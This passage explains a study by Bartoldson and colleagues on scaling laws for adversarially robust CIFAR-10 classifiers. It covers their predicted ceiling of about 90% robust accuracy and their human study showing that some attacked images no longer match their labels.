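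They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and theirs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With $N$ for the number of parameters, $D$ for the number of training images and $F$ for the FID, it can be written as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{c}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{e}$$

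The other letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, and only better images can reduce it. Even with perfect images ($F = 0$), a loss of $E$ remains, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert to an accuracy of about 90%.

They also fitted simpler rules for dividing computation between model size and data. For one of the best generators, the ideal model size grows as computation to the power 0.56, and the ideal number of images as computation to the power 0.43. With ten times as much computation, the model should be about 3.6 times as large and the dataset about 2.7 times as large. For the worst generator, the factors are 5.4 and 1.9, because adding poor images helps less.

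These rules showed that earlier models had used computation inefficiently. By following the rules, Bartoldson and colleagues matched the WideResNet-70-16's 70.69% with 20% less training computation and 70% less computation per prediction. A larger run then produced the model that scored 73.71%.

Reaching 90% by scaling alone isn't realistic. The paper estimates that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times more than 10²¹, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors such as the H100 or MI300.

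The 90% limit is extrapolated from models that used at most 316 million parameters and 100 million images, and a small error in the fitted constants could shift it by several points. The fit also uses accuracies from 40-step PGD, which are usually about one point higher than AutoAttack accuracies. The most important limitation for transformers is that every model in the fit was a WideResNet. ViT-L/2 scored higher with fewer unique images, so the constants may well differ for ViTs, but nobody has fitted the same formula to them.

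### When the attack changes the class

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked people to classify attacked images that had fooled their best model. From these answers, they estimate that people would agree with the original labels on only about 90% of AutoAttack's images. They attribute the remaining 10% to invalid images, which the attack changed so much that the original label no longer fits. One is labeled "horse" in the dataset, but people who see the attacked image disagree.

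This contradicts the assumption behind robust accuracy that changes within the budget do not alter an image's true class. A 32×32 image has so few pixels that, even with a budget as small as 8/255, a coordinated change to all of them can alter a faint outline or hide an animal's leg.

Attacks on robust networks are more likely to change what people see in an image. An attack can fool an ordinary network with a pattern that means nothing to a person, but a robust network ignores most such patterns, so the attack has to alter features that people use too. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that images made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily. That work used high-resolution ImageNet photographs and small ℓ2 changes, so the problem isn't limited to CIFAR.

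If 10% of attacked images are invalid and all of them are among the 26% that fool the model with 73.71% accuracy, they account for almost two fifths of its errors. The model would then be about 16 points behind people instead of 26. These numbers are rough because they come from a study that Bartoldson and colleagues describe as small-scale. Some CIFAR images are also hard to recognise without an attack, so it is difficult to tell whether a person's mistake comes from the perturbation or the blurry original.

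The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive but could be a coincidence, because one is a prediction of how well a WideResNet could learn with unlimited resources and the other is a measurement of how people label adversarial images made to fool one network.

A score of 100% would therefore be a questionable target even if someone could reach it. Robust accuracy counts only the original label as correct, so a classifier with a perfect score would have to keep answering "horse" for an image that people no longer see as a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues call perfect robustness impossible, which is true of a classifier that judges images as people do. By definition, another classifier could still score 100% as long as the allowed regions around images of different classes don't overlap, but it would score higher than people by disagreeing with them about what some altered images show.

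They recommend changing the attack so that it produces only images that still fit their labels. That is hard to do in a standard test. Each model gets its own adversarial images, so people would have to check a new set each time. An automatic check would need a classifier that already judges attacked images as people do.
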